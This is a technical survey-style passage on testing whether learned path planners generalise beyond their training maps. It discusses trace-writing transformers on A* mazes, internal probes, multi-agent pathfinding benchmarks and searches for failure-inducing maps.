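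Passing the turn-and-compare test is weak evidence that a planner works well, because a planner can be consistently wrong in every orientation. Sevincel tested two ways of reducing the average mismatch, measured relative to the size of the network's output. Training on randomly moved and turned problems reduced the mismatch to 0.018 and raised success by 2.1 points, while using the standard position reduced it to 0.017 and raised success by 30.1 points.

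Exact symmetry can even prevent a correct answer. Take this map:

```
.  .  .
S  #  G
.  .  .
```

If a map stays the same when flipped top to bottom, including its start and goal, it can have two shortest paths that are mirror images, one over an obstacle and one under it. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, explain that an equivariant network cannot give an output less symmetric than its input. On such a map, a network that marks path cells must therefore mark both routes or neither, unless it gets an extra input that breaks the tie. A network that guides A* avoids the problem because the search can break the tie itself. UPF's mirrored maps never have this symmetry because the goal always differs from its mirror images.

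### Maps tiled from a few patterns

A generator can also control repetition. Jian and colleagues designed six 4-by-4 patterns of safe ground and holes. Their generator builds each 16-by-16 map from 16 tiles, choosing a pattern at random for each tile. This allows 6¹⁶ maps, or about 2.8 trillion, but a planner that has learned the six patterns can infer the rest of a tile from a few of its cells.

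This system is designed to use the repetition. A vision-language model inspects one cell at a time, and an exact search program plans the route. The program treats every unseen cell as safe, finds a shortest path, and has the model inspect the unseen cells along it. If one is a hole, the program plans again. The model also proposes patterns from earlier maps, and the system weights each pattern by how well it predicts hidden cells. When the weighted prediction for a cell has at least 99% confidence, the system fills in the cell without inspecting it.

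| Method, using GPT-5.4 | Cells inspected per map | Total tokens per map | Correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patterns | 56 | 5,738 | 100% |
| Patterns with equal weights | 56 | about 5,880 | 100% |
| Patterns with learned weights | 32 | 3,399 | 90.8% |

The patterns cut the use of tokens (the units of text and image data the model processes) by 41%, but about one plan in eleven was wrong. With equal weights, the patterns saved no inspections, probably because the predictions never reached the 99% threshold.

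The written matching rule, which predicts a cell from the other 15 cells in its tile, does not fit these numbers. With 32 inspections, at most two tiles could have 15 known cells, so the rule would save at most two inspections instead of 24. The program presumably accepts partial matches, which can pick the wrong pattern. Anyone repeating the experiment should report how many cells a match requires.

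Jian and colleagues also describe 32-by-32 tiled maps for testing on larger maps, but report no score for them. Their larger-map result comes from Crafter, a two-dimensional resource-gathering game. Patterns and weights learned on 64-by-64 maps reduced inspections on 128-by-128 maps from 2,350 to 1,570, a 33% reduction, compared with 37% on the smaller maps. The regularity also held on the larger maps, so this test measures how well the reduction carries over to them, but not what happens when the patterns no longer hold.

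The method used to alter mirrored maps can fill that gap. The tester copies each tiled map and turns one safe cell on the shortest path into a hole, after checking that the changed tile matches none of the six patterns. If the system assumes that cell is safe, its route leads into the hole. A second test could replace all six patterns with new ones that have the same share of safe cells, while the system keeps its old ones. A careful system should then inspect about 56 cells again and make no more mistakes than it does without patterns.

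### When relying on a regularity is a skill

People rely on regularities too. Kryven and Curtis (2025), in *Cognitive maps are generative programs*, found that people moving through structured spaces plan in reusable pieces, and their model of this behaviour needs much less memory than planning without structure. *Map Induction* (2021) reports that people infer unseen parts of a map from the parts they have seen, and that adding this ability improved a planner with a limited view. In these cases the regularity supplies information the planner lacks. A planner that sees the whole map gains no information from symmetry, so symmetry can only save it computation.

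Whether this reliance is a fault depends on the maps the planner will be used on and on whether it treats the regularity as a fact or a hint. The maze solvers that Knutson and colleagues studied used a method that suited loop-free mazes and became a fault only when the mazes had loops. On the tiled maps, Jian and colleagues' system filled in cells as facts, and accuracy fell. In Crafter, the patterns only influenced which cell the model inspected next, and accuracy on the 64-by-64 maps stayed at 100%. A wrong hint there leads to extra inspections but cannot put a false cell into the map. Similarly, a learned heuristic for A* cannot change which cells are obstacles, though a bad one can lengthen the path.

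If a planner does rely on a pattern as if it always held, the tester can weigh the tokens saved against the harm from wrong plans. On the tiled maps, relying on patterns saved about 2,340 tokens per map and made 9.2% of the plans wrong. This is worthwhile only if a wrong plan does less harm than using an extra 2,340 / 0.092, or about 25,000, tokens, which is roughly the number needed to inspect all 256 cells one by one. The harm may be well below that limit for a game character that can try again, but not for a robot that falls into a hole.

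## Checking the method behind a correct path

Two planners can find the same correct path by methods that fail on different maps. If a planner writes out its search steps before the path, a program can check those steps too. Valmeekam and colleagues did this with transformers that write an A* trace and then a path. Some of the correct paths followed faulty traces, and models trained on traces from unrelated mazes learned about as much as models trained on correct traces.

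The models use the design of Qwen2.5, a small open language model, with the vocabulary cut to 944 tokens. They have about 380 million weights each and were trained from random weights on 500,000 mazes. The prompt lists the start, the goal and every wall cell.

### What the step checker checks

Take the small map used earlier to explain A*, in which S stands beside the dead-end cell d. With columns and rows numbered from 0 at the bottom left, its trace begins:

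```
close 1 0 c0 c3
create 0 0 c1 c4
create 2 0 c1 c2
close 2 0 c1 c2
close 0 0 c1 c4
create 0 1 c2 c5
```

A "create" step adds a cell to A*'s list, and a "close" step expands it. The first two numbers in each step are the cell's column and row, and the values marked c are g and h. The third line adds d, with g = 1 and h = 2.

The checker replays the trace with these rules:

```
for each step:
    create: the cell must be open and next to the last closed cell
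    close: the cell must be on the list and not already closed
at the end:
    the goal must be closed
    the path must match the one that the steps produce
```

A trace can pass even if the model didn't follow A*. The paper's error types don't cover the order in which the model closes cells or the neighbours it leaves out. A model that had already worked out the path could write only the steps along it, going left from S and around the top, and the trace would pass even though A* closes d first. A stricter checker would recalculate g and h, confirm that each "close" step takes a cell with the lowest f, and look for missing neighbours.

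Trace lengths give some evidence that the Wilson-trained model also writes out the exploration. On Wilson mazes, the rank correlation between the lengths of its traces and those of A* is 0.98, so mazes with longer A* traces almost always get longer traces from the model. The ordinary correlation is only 0.40, probably because some outputs are far too long.

### Results on five generators

One model was trained on Wilson mazes and the other on random-wall maps from the Searchformer generator. Each was then tested on 1,000 new tasks from each of five generators. For each model, the table gives the percentage of tasks with a correct path, not necessarily the shortest, then the percentage of those paths that follow a valid trace.

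| Test maps | Wilson model, correct path | Wilson model, valid trace | Random-wall model, correct path | Random-wall model, valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9% | 97.7% | 40.8% | 89.0% |
| Kruskal | 83.2% | 97.2% | 44.6% | 93.0% |
| Depth-first | 54.0% | 92.0% | 19.9% | 85.4% |
| Random walk | 0.0% | – | 62.1% | 85.2% |
| Random walls | 0.0% | – | 56.2% | 81.1% |

The random-wall model solves 62.1% of the random-walk tasks and 56.2% of the random-wall tasks, so the zeros do not mean that those tasks are too hard for a network of this design. Route length could explain the Wilson model's lower score on depth-first mazes, which tend to have long routes. The 3.3-point gap between Wilson and Kruskal mazes is within the margin of error.

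The random-wall model scores higher on unfamiliar random-walk maps than on random-wall maps, probably because the random-walk tasks are easier. The Searchformer generator rejects easy tasks, while the random-walk tasks are not filtered this way. Qwen3-8B, a larger language model, solved 14.5% of the random-walk tasks without training on these mazes, but only 0.2% of the random-wall tasks. In a second training run of the random-wall model, the two scores were almost equal, at 66.3% and 64.9%.

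Comparing the random-wall model with a second copy trained on random-walk maps would show how much it loses on them.

Further training weakened the link between correct paths and valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues continued training the random-wall model by reinforcement learning, using 10,000 new maps of the same kind. Its success rate on such maps rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying these figures shows that tasks with both a correct path and a valid trace fell from 46% to 39% of the total, so the whole gain came from correct paths with faulty traces.

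### Longer problems

A* works however long the search is, so a model that had fully learned it should handle longer searches than those it trained on. To test this, the researchers trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces have 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, with equal numbers in each 500-token band.

| Length of A* trace | Correct path | Valid trace, among correct paths | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
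| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% | 67.9% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% | 59.6% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% | 8.4% |

Longer outputs give a model more chances to make a mistake, which explains only part of the drop. Suppose every token carried the same small risk of a fatal mistake. Given the model's 67.8% success rate on traces averaging about 2,250 tokens, we would expect about 52% and 48% on the two longer sets, well above the actual scores. We would also expect about 92% on the short traces, where the model scored 72.8%. The model does worse than predicted on traces both shorter and longer than those it was trained on, so unfamiliar length seems to be a problem in itself.

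### Steps from unrelated mazes

Lehnert and colleagues attributed the benefit of A* traces to the model imitating a search that leads to the path. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the traces among the training mazes, so that each maze kept its correct path but received the trace of a different maze. The table compares the percentage of tasks solved by models trained on correct traces and by models trained on swapped ones.

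| Training maps | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Random walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9 → 83.3 | 83.2 → 85.0 | 54.0 → 52.6 | 0.0 → 11.7 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Random walls, first run | 40.8 → 45.8 | 44.6 → 51.0 | 19.9 → 29.0 | 62.1 → 95.4 | 56.2 → 89.1 |
| Random walls, second run | 43.3 → 48.5 | 44.3 → 54.9 | 20.6 → 30.7 | 66.3 → 87.8 | 64.9 → 86.8 |

None of the swapped models' traces was valid for the maze in the prompt. Yet a model trained on Wilson mazes with paths but no traces solved only 10.0% of new Wilson mazes, so even irrelevant traces helped a great deal.

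The swapped models may do better partly because they produce malformed text less often. Across all five generators, 31% of the first random-wall model's outputs contained malformed text, compared with 4.5% for its swapped counterpart. A model trained on correct traces has to write an unfamiliar kind of trace for an unfamiliar kind of map, whereas a swapped model can write the same kind of trace for any map. Replacing the traces with filler text of the same length, without any coordinates, would show whether the content of the swapped traces matters.

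The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to find paths without relevant steps, but not that a model trained on correct steps ignores them. To test whether such a model uses the steps, one could take a map with two equally short routes and write a valid trace for each. If swapping one trace for the other changes the model's path, the model is using the steps.

A pretrained model gave different results. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the traces written as English sentences.

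| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Random walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Paths only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The paper calls these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, but correct traces clearly beat swapped ones on all three generators that differ most from the training mazes. Swapped traces also gave no clear benefit over paths alone. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) repeats the swap with grade-school maths problems and finds a similar limit, as the swapped model's accuracy drops sharply compared with models trained on correct traces when the number of operations grows.

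In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) accept that a model's intermediate steps improve accuracy, but argue that users should not read them as an account of how the model reached its answer. For a tester, a valid trace is therefore weak evidence about the method unless changing the trace also changes the path.

### Why the Wilson model scored zero

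The Wilson-trained model solved none of the 2,000 random-walk and random-wall tasks. Palod and colleagues also tested a Wilson-trained model on 100 grids with an empty interior, and it solved five. Some outputs reached the 32,000-token limit. In the paper's example of such a grid, A* finishes after closing eight cells.

Wall density is unlikely to explain a drop in a model's success from 80% to 5%. Walls fill 50.1% of a Wilson maze, 30% to 50% of a random-wall map and, because of the outer layers, 46.2% of an empty grid. The Wilson maze and the empty grid therefore differ by only about four percentage points.

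Loops and open areas are more plausible causes, because both change what a correct trace looks like. In a perfect maze, A* can reach each cell from only one side, so a model can write a "create" step for every open neighbour except the cell that the search came from. On a map with loops, some neighbours are already on the list, and A* leaves them out. In the empty-grid example, expanding cell (17, 11) adds (17, 12) to the list, so A* does not add it again when it expands (18, 12). A model cannot learn this check from Wilson mazes, because they have no loops.

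The model might close the same cell twice. The checker recorded this as the first error in only 0.04% of the Wilson model's outputs, but it does not examine the steps of outputs that contain malformed text, which made up 36% of the total. A tester should check the steps up to the point where the text becomes malformed, count repeated "create" steps, and report the errors for each generator separately.

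A transformer can still find valid paths when a maze has a few loops. Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested a much smaller model, which outputs only a path, on 6-by-6 depth-first mazes. It gave valid paths on 84.0% of the loop-free mazes and 87.1% of the mazes with extra openings. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B also solved many random-walk maps, although its fine-tuning mazes had no loops or open areas.

The prompt is another possible cause. Every Wilson prompt lists 451 walls, using three tokens for each, so the trace always starts at the same position. A random-wall map has 270 to 450 walls, so its trace starts up to 543 tokens earlier. Even on the empty grids, which have 416 walls, the trace starts 105 tokens earlier than in any training example. A model that relied on the fixed position could fail on a map it would otherwise solve.

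These controls separate the explanations:

| Possible cause | Control | What stays as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | Wilson maze with one wall opened and one dead-end cell blocked | 451 walls, narrow corridors |
| Open areas | Wilson maze with a 3-by-3 room cleared and one dead-end cell blocked for each wall removed | 451 walls, narrow corridors elsewhere |
| Number of walls or length of input | Wilson maze on a 14-by-14 lattice, which has 509 walls | no loops, no open areas |
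| Length of input alone | Ordinary Wilson maze with the goal listed several times in the prompt | the map itself |

The room also creates alternative routes, so a tester needs to compare its results with those for the single loop. Blocking dead ends slightly disturbs the lattice too. To measure that effect, a tester can take another set of mazes, block a dead end and open a wall cell that touches only one corridor, which adds a short stub but no loop. If the model does as well on the 14-by-14 mazes as on ordinary ones, a modest change in the number of walls or the length of the prompt cannot explain its failure on the empty grids.

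The swapped-trace results suggest that writing the trace is also part of the problem. The swapped Wilson model trained on the same mazes and prompts, yet solved 11.7% of the random-walk maps.

#### Different descriptions of the same maze

The way a prompt describes a maze can matter as much as the maze. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on small depth-first mazes with extra openings, 50 of each size. The prompts either listed the connections between cells or drew the maze as rows of characters. On mazes from 5 by 5 to 7 by 7, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) solved 80% to 86% with the lists and 16% to 34% with the drawings.

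They interpret this as evidence against a robust internal model of space. The model may instead plan well but misread the drawing. Asking it to convert each drawing into a list of connections before planning would help distinguish these explanations. Performance also depends on the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on almost all the 5-by-5 mazes with a plain prompt, but solved 78% when told to reason step by step first.

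Opening a wall shortens a prompt that lists walls but lengthens one that lists connections. A tester who compares generators should therefore keep the prompt format fixed and check how each change to the map affects the prompt.

### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also look for the map in a network's internal state, the numbers it computes as it reads the prompt. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the map from those numbers. Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained probes on the state at a single token, the marker that opens the path, and reconstructed nearly the whole maze. This shows that the state at that token contains this information, but not that the network uses it to choose a path.

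In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) changed this information to test whether transformers use it. They trained their models on small loop-free mazes, using prompts that listed each maze's connections. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features stood for single connections. Switching on the feature for a missing connection often made the model plan as if the connection existed. Switching off the feature for a real connection worked less well.

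One of these models failed when a prompt listed more connections than any prompt in training. But when the researchers added a connection by switching on the model's feature for it, without lengthening the prompt, the path changed as expected in 35% of cases. The model could therefore handle some mazes whose descriptions were too long for it, and anyone who tested only its paths would have attributed those failures to the mazes themselves.

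That model learned a separate code for each position in the text. Only models with rotary encoding, which represents positions by rotating the model's internal numbers, had any success with longer prompts. Qwen2.5 uses rotary encoding, so input length alone is less likely to explain the Wilson model's zeros, though the controls would still have to rule it out.

A good internal map does not guarantee good planning. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan. Earlier researchers had reconstructed a street map from the model's outputs, and it was so tangled that they concluded the model had not learned the city. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the intersection from the model's internal state with at least 90% accuracy.

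They also showed that the model uses this map. In 200 test scenes, they changed the model's internal position to another intersection next to the goal, and the model then chose the correct move from that intersection 93% of the time. It chose that move 8% of the time when they changed the position to a random intersection, and never when they left the position unchanged. Testers need these comparisons because large random edits can also change a network's output.

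The model failed mainly because it lost track of its position. The test rides had a median distance of 32 moves between start and goal, compared with 9 in training. Many of them reached a point where at least 60 moves had been made and at least 20 remained, which almost never happened in training. There the internal signal for the current intersection weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate in a test with forced detours from 63.1% to 71.9%.

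This finding changes what the developer should fix, because a model with a poor map needs better coverage of the streets, while one that loses its position may need practice on long rides. A version trained only on shortest routes did have a poor map, with 12.7% of intersections identifiable to the same standard, and it failed every detour test.

The Manhattan model stores one city in its weights, whereas a maze planner must read a new map from every prompt. The same methods could still show where the Wilson-trained model fails. A tester would train probes to predict the walls of both Wilson and random-wall maps from the model's internal state at a single token after the prompt, then repeat this on an untrained network. If the probes work only on Wilson mazes, the model is probably failing to encode the unfamiliar map. If they work equally well on both, the next step is to edit one wall in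 the internal state and check whether the trace goes around it.

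## Searching for maps on which a planner fails

A tester can search for maps on which a particular planner does badly, rather than choosing maps without knowing how the planner will do on them, as in the tests described so far. Researchers have tried both approaches on multi-agent pathfinding, in which many robots move at the same time on one grid, each to its own goal. In each time step, a robot can wait or move one cell up, down, left or right, and no two robots may end up in the same cell or swap places.

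Here, a task is a map with a start and a goal for every robot. The cost of a solution is the number of time steps each robot takes to reach its goal and stay there, added up over all robots.

### POGEMA's fixed test set

Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues (2024), in *POGEMA*, provide map generators and a fixed set of 3,376 tasks on six types of map.

| Map type | Origin | Size | Maps | Robots per task |
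|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | generated | 17 to 21 cells a side | 128 | 8–64 |
| Random | generated | 17 to 21 cells a side | 128 | 8–64 |
| Warehouse | one fixed layout | 33 by 46 | 1 | 32–192 |
| City tiles | pieces of city maps | 64 by 64 | 128 | 64–256 |
| Cities | whole city maps | 256 by 256 | 8 | 1 |
| Puzzles | made by hand | 5 by 5 | 16 | 2–4 |

POGEMA's out-of-distribution score is the lowest cost that any planner in the comparison achieved on a task, divided by the tested planner's cost. If the lowest cost is 4,000 and the tested planner's is 5,000, the score is 0.8. A planner that leaves any robot short of its goal scores 0. An average of 0.5 could therefore mean that a planner solved half the tasks at the lowest cost, or all of them at twice that cost. Adding a stronger planner to the comparison can lower the other planners' scores.

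Only the city tiles count towards this score. Each city map yields 16 tiles, so the 128 tiles come from only eight maps, and a bootstrap should resample the maps, not the tiles. The city tiles are also larger than the generated maps and hold more robots, so a low score may be due to size or the number of robots rather than the layout.

The number of robots can also be unfamiliar to a planner. On whole city maps with a single robot, the learned planner SCRIMP took 756 steps on average, compared with 180 for LaCAM, a fast classical planner that controls all robots centrally. Skrynnik and colleagues suggest that the absence of other robots may be unfamiliar to SCRIMP, whose robots normally exchange messages.

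### Learned planners on warehouses and cities

In *MAPF-GPT*, Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to imitate LaCAM on 10,000 mazes and 2,500 random maps. Each robot chooses its own moves based on what is nearby. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the version with 6 million weights and by a copy trained without distances to the goal as an input.

| Planner | Mazes | Random | Warehouse | City tiles |
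|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPF-GPT | 74.6% | 97.6% | 94.1% | 82.0% |
| Without distances to the goal | 15.1% | 25.8% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

MAPF-GPT solved more tasks on both unfamiliar map types than on mazes, which supplied 90% of its training examples. Mazes are harder, because robots block each other in corridors one cell wide.

The second row helps explain why the planner succeeds on city maps. For every open cell in an 11-by-11 window, each robot receives the shortest-path distance to its goal, calculated from the full map. The network doesn't have to find a route through an unfamiliar city, so its success there is mainly evidence that it can coordinate robots on new layouts.

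MAPF-GPT's successor, MAPF-GPT-DDG, is trained on its own failures. In *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning*, Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2025) let the network move the robots and used LaCAM to estimate the remaining cost at every sixteenth step. Where that estimate rose most, they gave LaCAM more time to plan and trained the network on the better plan. The new training tasks were again on mazes and random maps, but the planner also improved on the warehouse. With 2 million weights, it beat the 85-million-weight MAPF-GPT on the warehouse, although SCRIMP still did better, and it roughly matched the larger MAPF-GPT on city tiles.

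Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAILGUN*, trained a single network that chooses a move for every cell of the map, so one network controls all the robots. It trained on 180 mazes with up to 128 robots. On the warehouse, its success depends heavily on the number of robots:

| Robots | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 160 | 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCAM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
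| RAILGUN | 100% | 98% | 75% | 23% | 2% | 0% |

RAILGUN had trained with 128 robots on smaller maps, so an unfamiliar number of robots cannot explain the 23%. One possible cause is the layout. Another is that every robot starts at the left or right side of this map and has its goal in the middle, which concentrates traffic. On city tiles, RAILGUN solved up to 60% of tasks with 192 or 256 robots.

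Tang and colleagues also report that SCRIMP solved 17% of warehouse tasks with 64 robots and none with 96 or more. These figures conflict with the results Andreychuk and colleagues published after correcting an error in how they had run SCRIMP. In those results, SCRIMP beats every other learned planner they tested when the warehouse has more than 128 robots. Tang and colleagues may have used uncorrected figures, so their comparison with SCRIMP needs rerunning.

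A fixed set of maps can also stop being useful. Some planners, such as those in *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Suzuki and Okumura, 2026), train on warehouses, so a warehouse is no longer an unfamiliar type of map for them. Scores can also get too close to 100% to reveal weaknesses. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that its learned planner, combined with a procedure that prevents collisions, solved 1,598 of 1,600 tasks on Moving AI maps.

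### How QD-MAPPER grows difficult maps

*QD-MAPPER* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for maps that are hard for a chosen planner. To find many different hard maps, it sorts maps into a table by two features and keeps the hardest map found for each combination.

```
repeat until the planner has faced 10,000 maps:
    draw weights for a batch of small neural networks
    let each network grow a map from the same seed map
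    repair each map, changing as few cells as possible
    run the planner on five tasks per map
    use the map's features to find its place in the table
    keep the map if it is harder than the one already there
    favour weights like those that improved the table
```

Each network is a neural cellular automaton, like the maze solver described earlier, but it builds a map instead of solving one, over many rounds of updates (50 in the paper's example). Its advantage is that a shared local rule produces regular patterns, such as rows of corridors, instead of speckle. The network does not reduce the number of values to search over. An earlier version, in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generate Multi-Agent Path Finding Benchmark Maps* (Qian, Zhang and Li, 2024), used networks with 1,730 weights each, while a 32-by-32 map has only 1,024 cells.

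The repair step connects all open cells and keeps the share of obstacles between 30% and 70%. The two table features are the number of obstacles and how much the map's 3-by-3 patterns of open and blocked cells differ from those in the Moving AI mazes.

The measure of hardness depends on the planner. For four planners that can run out of time, it is the average running time, up to a limit of 20 seconds. The other two choose one step at a time and tend to get stuck, so their measure is based on the share of robots that reach their goals.

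### The planners and the patterns that defeated them

One of the six planners, Learn to Follow (LTF), is learned. It finds a path for each robot separately, then uses a network to move the robots along these paths without colliding. Its developers designed it for robots that receive a new goal whenever they reach one, so Qian and colleagues changed it to stop each robot at its first goal. They did not test MAPF-GPT or RAILGUN.

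*QD-MAPPER* (2024), the full version of the paper, reports reruns on four selected maps per planner, with 200 tasks per map. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among each planner's four maps. For PIBT and LTF, the paper defines success as the share of robots that reach their goals, so these figures are not comparable with POGEMA's.

| Planner | Method | Robots | Lowest | Highest |
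|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS | finds the cheapest joint plan | 50 | 0% | 78% |
| EECBS | allows up to 1.5 times the cheapest cost | 50 | 0% | 100% |
| PBS | decides which robots have priority | 50 | 0% | 88% |
| LaCAM3 | combines fast rules with search | 100 | 5% | 98% |
| PIBT | follows fixed rules, one step at a time | 150 | 12% | 96% |
| LTF | learned, follows planned paths | 150 | 8% | 98% |

LaCAM3 had reportedly solved 99% of the standard benchmark for this problem, but it solved between 5% and 18% of tasks on three of the four maps selected for it. These three maps have long corridors joined by openings one cell wide. The other planners also failed on maps with similar corridors. PBS also failed on one map by reporting no solution rather than running out of time.

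LTF did worst, at 8%, on a map with many obstacles and long corridors. It scored 27% and 30% on two maps with fewer obstacles but many dead ends. These failures are not clear evidence that its network relies on familiar layouts, because PIBT, which doesn't use learning, also has trouble with long corridors. Crowding also matters. On a map with the maximum of 717 obstacles, 150 robots fill almost half of the 307 open cells.

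Qian and colleagues then searched for maps with the largest difference between two planners. These are four of the maps from the comparison of PIBT and LTF:

| Map | PIBT | LTF |
|---|---|---|
| a (many dead ends) | 70% | 56% |
| b | 80% | 96% |
| c | 52% | 80% |
| d (large open areas) | 96% | 96% |

An earlier comparison on warehouse maps had found LTF better than PIBT, but the search shows that this ranking can reverse. On maps with more than half their cells blocked, PIBT generally did better by 5 to 10 percentage points, although LTF still did better on some of the most complex ones. The ranking of the two classical planners, EECBS and PBS, also reversed between maps. EECBS solved 95.5% of tasks on one map and PBS solved 69.5%, while on another map EECBS solved 56.5% and PBS solved 96.5%.

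### Average performance and the existence of failures

Testing a planner on a fixed set of maps estimates its average performance over the maps that someone chose to include. A search can prove that failures exist, but it does not estimate how common they are. If a planner fails on one in every 10,000 maps from some generator, a test on 1,000 random maps has only about a 10% chance of including such a map. A search might find several, but its results would not show that they were rare.

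Each place in QD-MAPPER's table keeps only the hardest map found, so the share of hard maps in the table is not a failure rate either. Other maps with the same features may be easy. In the 2024 experiment, two maps looked alike and had nearly the same values on both features, yet EECBS solved 43.75% of tasks on one and 92% on the other. Qian, Zhang and Li suspect that shorter corridors on the second map left more room for robots to pass.

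Finding no failures is weak evidence that none exist. The networks may be unable to generate the pattern that causes failures, or the search may have stopped too early. Each search with CBS or EECBS took more than 12 hours, and each search with LTF or PIBT took six to seven hours.

Searching also favours maps that look hard by chance. If a planner had an 80% chance of solving each task on every map, it would fail at least three of five tasks on about 6% of maps, or nearly 600 out of 10,000. A tester should therefore rerun the planner on every reported map with new tasks, as Qian and colleagues did for selected maps.

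A planner's worst-case results can be much worse than its average results. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), a learned planner's success rate on small POGEMA maps fell from 95.8% to 2.5% under the strongest attack, which altered the robots' observations but not the maps.

A tester can sometimes find a weakness without a special search by grouping ordinary test results by map feature. *MAPF-World* (2025) reports that the share of robots reaching their goals fell from 92% on open maps to 45% on maps with narrow corridors. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) uses measured weaknesses to decide which new environments to generate for agents that look for objects in houses. One agent's success fell by 28.5 points when the target was visible from few places in its room. Another's fell by 37.3 points when the target stayed out of sight for most of the route.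 Once testers know the feature, they can use a generator to vary it directly, and they can count how often it occurs in real buildings to judge roughly how much it matters.

### Impossible tasks and maps that are hard for everyone

Connecting all the open cells does not guarantee that a task with several robots has a solution. In both of these maps, robots A and B have to exchange positions:

```
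#  #  #        #  .  #
A  .  B        A  .  B
```

The task on the left is impossible because the robots cannot pass each other. On the right, A moves to the middle and then up into the side cell as B enters the middle. B continues to A's old position while A returns to the middle, and A then moves to B's old position. A takes four steps and B three, so the cost is 7. If the robots could pass through each other, the cost would be 4.

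A search that rewards only failure may fill its table with impossible tasks. LaCAM failed on about 3% of the tasks generated for training MAPF-GPT, partly because some were impossible and partly because it ran out of time. A task is known to be possible if any planner solves it, but one that every planner fails may or may not be possible.

A classical baseline also helps with maps that are hard for everyone. In the comparison of EECBS and PBS, maps with more than half their cells blocked were usually too hard for both. To look for weaknesses specific to a learned planner, a tester can score only the tasks that a classical planner solves:

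```
for each new map:
    reject it if it breaks the realism rules
    draw tasks until the classical planner has solved 20,
        or reject the map after 100 attempts
    run the learned planner on those 20 tasks
    hardness = share of the 20 tasks that it fails
```

Every failure found this way is on a solvable task. The results cannot show which of the two planners is better, because the procedure discards the tasks on which the classical planner fails. The maps that Qian and colleagues publish have a similar limitation. Those on which LaCAM3 failed are useful for testing a new planner, but using them to compare that planner with LaCAM3 would be unfair to LaCAM3.

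### Keeping the search realistic

A corridor map on which a warehouse planner fails matters little if nobody would build such a warehouse. One remedy is to compare each map's 3-by-3 patterns with those of real warehouses instead of mazes, and reject maps that differ too much. The repair step can enforce further rules, such as a minimum aisle width. However, small patterns capture little of the overall layout, so a map could pass the pattern check and still have its loading docks in an unrealistic place.

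A stricter approach is to vary a real layout. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, a 2026 paper, tests a planner trained on one warehouse layout on four variants of it. One has shorter aisles, one has longer aisles, one swaps the docks for incoming and outgoing goods, and one alternates the two kinds of dock around the edge. With 120 robots, the learned planner completed more deliveries than both classical baselines on every variant. Its lead was largest on the two variants that caused the most congestion, the one with longer aisles and the one with alternating docks.

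These four variants are fixed, but a tester could search the same family of maps by letting an optimiser choose the aisle length, the dock positions and the number of robots. The tester could then describe a failure in terms a warehouse designer could use, such as the aisle length at which the robots start to block each other. The range of settings has to come from real warehouses, because otherwise the optimiser will tend to choose the longest aisles and the most robots it can.

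## From generated maps to real ones

Predicting how a planner will do in a real building from its score on generated maps requires an assumption that testing on generated maps cannot prove, however many are used.

### What a perfect score supports

Suppose a planner solves all 1,000 test tasks, each on a new random map from the same generator. If its true failure rate on that generator were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.3% and lower when p is higher. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate on that generator is below about 0.3%. With one failure in 1,000 the limit rises to about 0.5%, and with three to about 0.8%.

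This statement covers one trained network and one generator, with its settings, filters and rule for choosing starts and goals. It also assumes the tasks are independent. If the 1,000 tasks used only 100 maps, and all tasks on a map succeeded or failed together, the limit would be 3%.

The calculation doesn't predict how a planner will perform on other maps. For example, a planner that fills dead ends would get a perfect score on loop-free mazes but fail in a building with two routes between rooms.

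### Assumptions that could bridge the gap

A tester who wants to extend the result to real maps can choose from several assumptions and check each one, at least partly.

| Assumption | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The generator also produces maps like the real ones, only less often | Measure density, corridor width, loops and dead ends on both, and look for real maps outside the generated range |
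| Difficulty depends only on features the tester has measured | Sort tasks by those features and compare success on generated and real maps within each group |
| The tested kinds of map are a random sample of the kinds the planner will meet | State how the tester chose them, and leave out one kind at a time during training |
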